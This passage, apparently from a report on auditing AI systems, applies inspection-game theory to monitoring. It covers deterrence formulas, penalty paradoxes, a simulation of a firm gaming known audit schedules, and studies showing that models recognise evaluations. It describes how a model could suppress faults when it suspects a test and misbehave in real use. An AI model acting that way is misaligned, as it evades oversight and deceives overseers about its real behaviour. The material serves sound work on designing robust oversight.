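"Impossible" means that even an inspection in every period wouldn't deter misbehavior. Several checks per period can make up for a weak test, but only if their misses are independent. The misses aren't independent if the provider has found a reliable way to spot the probes.

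The formula also shows why operators can't deter most abusive users. If a new account is free, L is close to zero and q would have to exceed 100%. Even a real penalty has little effect when few replies are sampled. The worked example scores 1,000 of every 330,000 replies, so a single harmful request has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. With a judge that catches 77% of bad replies, the penalty would have to be about 430 times the gain. Operators therefore have to block such requests by screening all traffic.

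If the violator keeps the gain even when caught, the threshold rises to g/(dL). A heavy penalty also hurts honest parties if the test sometimes flags them by mistake. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the honest reseller in the example would lose an average of $900 per check, nearly half of what a dishonest one gains in a month. The customer should therefore confirm an alarm with a second, larger test before ending the contract.

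### Why heavier penalties can mean fewer inspections

In the basic inspection game, heavier penalties lower the required q but don't reduce violations. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the political scientist George Tsebelis found that, in equilibrium, a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for a pair of AI models. A "solver" model answers questions and is tempted to give a persuasive but wrong answer. An "auditor" model decides whether to have the answer examined, at a cost. Each side randomizes only if the other's behavior leaves it indifferent, which gives

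- share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)
- audit rate = temptation / (reward for a good answer − reward after a catch)

The solver's penalty appears only in the second line, so a heavier penalty reduces auditing but doesn't change the share of good answers. If the temptation is worth 1 and the difference in the solver's rewards is 5, the auditor examines 20% of answers. If a heavier penalty widens the difference to 10, the auditor examines 10%. With a catch worth 10, an audit costing 1 and a false alarm costing 2, the share of good answers is 9/12 = 75% in both cases. At that share, the auditor breaks even on each audit. If the share rose, the auditor would lose by auditing and would cut back, and the solver would start to cheat again. Reducing the cost of an audit to 0.4, however, raises the share of good answers to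 80%.

This conclusion changes when the inspector collects the fine, as in the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyze. A larger fine then makes inspecting more attractive, and violations fall. The conclusion also changes when the inspector commits to audit probabilities in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study such an auditor, who then faces the worst equilibrium the other parties can choose. In their model, heavier penalties or cheaper audits never hurt the auditor.

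The paradox therefore applies to an inspector who is free to check less. Examples are a company that halves its monitoring budget after a quiet year and an adaptive scheme that samples less after good results. Against a strategic party, the operator should set a minimum rate of checking and keep to it however good the results look.

For a model, the "penalty" is a change to its weights during training. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behavior more or less likely, and don't assume that the model thinks about rewards. They trained two small models, one as a programmer and one as a code reviewer, with software that kept adjusting the rewards. The programmer's share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, while fixed rewards left it at about 60%, though each method had only one training run. On a different set of problems, wrong answers were still a third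 less common than with the simplest fixed rewards. This was partly because the model often declined to answer, which also meant it solved fewer problems overall.

### A simulated firm that games its audits

How much does secrecy about the schedule matter? Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. An auditor checks some of the rounds and learns the true figure there. The auditor flags a report if it differs from the truth by more than

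1.96 × √(reported figure × (1 − reported figure) / n),

where n is the number of cases behind the report. The researchers combined five ways of misreporting with five audit policies and ran each combination 30 times.

One simulated firm knew the audit dates, reported honestly in those rounds, and overstated its figure by 0.05 in all the others. No audit policy caught it in any run. Drawing the dates at random made no difference as long as the auditor published them. Auditing more often after a suspicious result also failed, because every audited report was accurate.

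The researchers then kept the random dates private. A firm that overstated in every round was caught in all 30 runs, on average between the second and third rounds. A firm that guessed the dates and reported honestly only on those was also caught in every run, though slightly later.

These results follow almost directly from the setup. With 1,000 cases per report, an overstatement of 0.05 always exceeds the auditor's threshold of about 0.03, so the first audit of a false report catches it. With four audits in 12 rounds, a firm guessing the schedule would get all four dates right once in 495 tries. A firm that overstated less often would be much harder to catch. Audits on a private schedule would miss it two times in three if it overstated in only one round, and one time in four if it did so in three rounds. Keeping the schedule secret means the firm can't be certain of escaping, but when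 violations are few, only more audits can make detection likely.

A firm can also avoid detection by basing its report on a small sample. When the firm cut the cases behind its report from 1,000 to 100, the auditor's threshold rose from 0.031 to 0.098, and the same overstatement of 0.05 passed every ordinary audit. Extra audits didn't help, since each used the same high threshold. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught the firm at the first audit. That rule would also flag an honest firm with few customers, so an auditor might instead choose the sample directly from the firm's records.

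Burnat and Davidson state the limits of their simulation. The data are synthetic and don't draw on any real platform's records. The firm has no profits or fines, so the simulation can't show whether cheating would be worthwhile or what a clever firm would try next. The auditor also learns the exact truth at every audit, which no real auditor does.

An auditor's published priorities can distort a developer's behavior even if every report is honest. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that knows which kinds of harm the auditor will follow up and directs its safety work accordingly. In one example with three equal harms, the developer puts 0.18 units of effort into each when the auditor's attention is even. When the auditor concentrates on one harm, the developer puts 0.38 units into that one and 0.05 into each of the others.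 This can be a good outcome if the favored harm is the worst, but it leaves the other two almost untreated, and a monitor that tracks only the favored harm would record an improvement.

### When the check itself is recognizable

Random timing fails if the inspected party can recognize a check when it arrives, and AI models are increasingly able to do this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

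A model that can recognize tests when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it's being tested when unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers didn't test. Measurements inside models also suggest that they can tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

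It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI has stated that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's sense of being tested. In some, safety-related behavior changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, as when Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after concluding that their environment was simulated.

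A model that recognizes tests imperfectly could still hide much of its misbehavior. Suppose a model's suspicion that it is being tested follows one bell curve in tests and another of equal width in real use, with an AUROC of 0.89. If it suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, it also does so in about 54% of actual tests. If it then suppresses a new fault whenever it suspects a test, the probes would show a rise in bad replies from 1% to about 1.5% when the true rise is to 2%. The Shewhart chart in the worked example takes about 250 hours to detect a rise to 1.5%, compared with 46 hours for a rise to 2%. A more cautious model, which misbehaved only when it was nearly sure that nobody was testing it, would be even harder to catch, because it could misbehave in about half of real conversations but only 5% of tests.

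In the deterrence formula, recognition of probes lowers d, and no schedule can restore it. Scoring real conversations, selected at random after the model has replied, avoids this problem because nothing in the input indicates whether anyone will read the conversation. This also works against a provider that gives probes special treatment, because the customer judges the answers its own users received.

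Real traffic contains few of the dangerous requests that a stress test would include, and a change in users' questions can look like a change in the model. Developers can partly address these problems by reusing real conversations as probes. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model answer instead. It uses the frequency of bad replies as a forecast, which it can check against real traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents the method as an addition to stress tests, which are still needed for rare dangers. Outsiders without access to a developer's traffic can use public collections of chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, recommend using real conversations alongside handwritten prompts, which a model may recognize as tests.

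Reused conversations can also look like tests. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with new ones, and traces of the model that wrote the original still affected how much the result seemed like a test. An operator can estimate how much this matters by comparing the rate of bad replies on reused conversations with the rate on fresh traffic from the same week. If the rate on fresh traffic is clearly higher, and the questions and the judge are the same, the probes no longer measure what users get.
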